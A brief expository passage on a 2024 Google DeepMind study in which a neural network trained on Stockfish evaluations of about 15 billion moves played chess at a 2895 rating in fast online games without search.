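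Chess has no known rule like this, but a neural network can provide an approximate one. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to predict Stockfish's evaluation of each legal move in a position. Without doing any search, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. The researchers created the training data by running Stockfish on about 15 billion moves.
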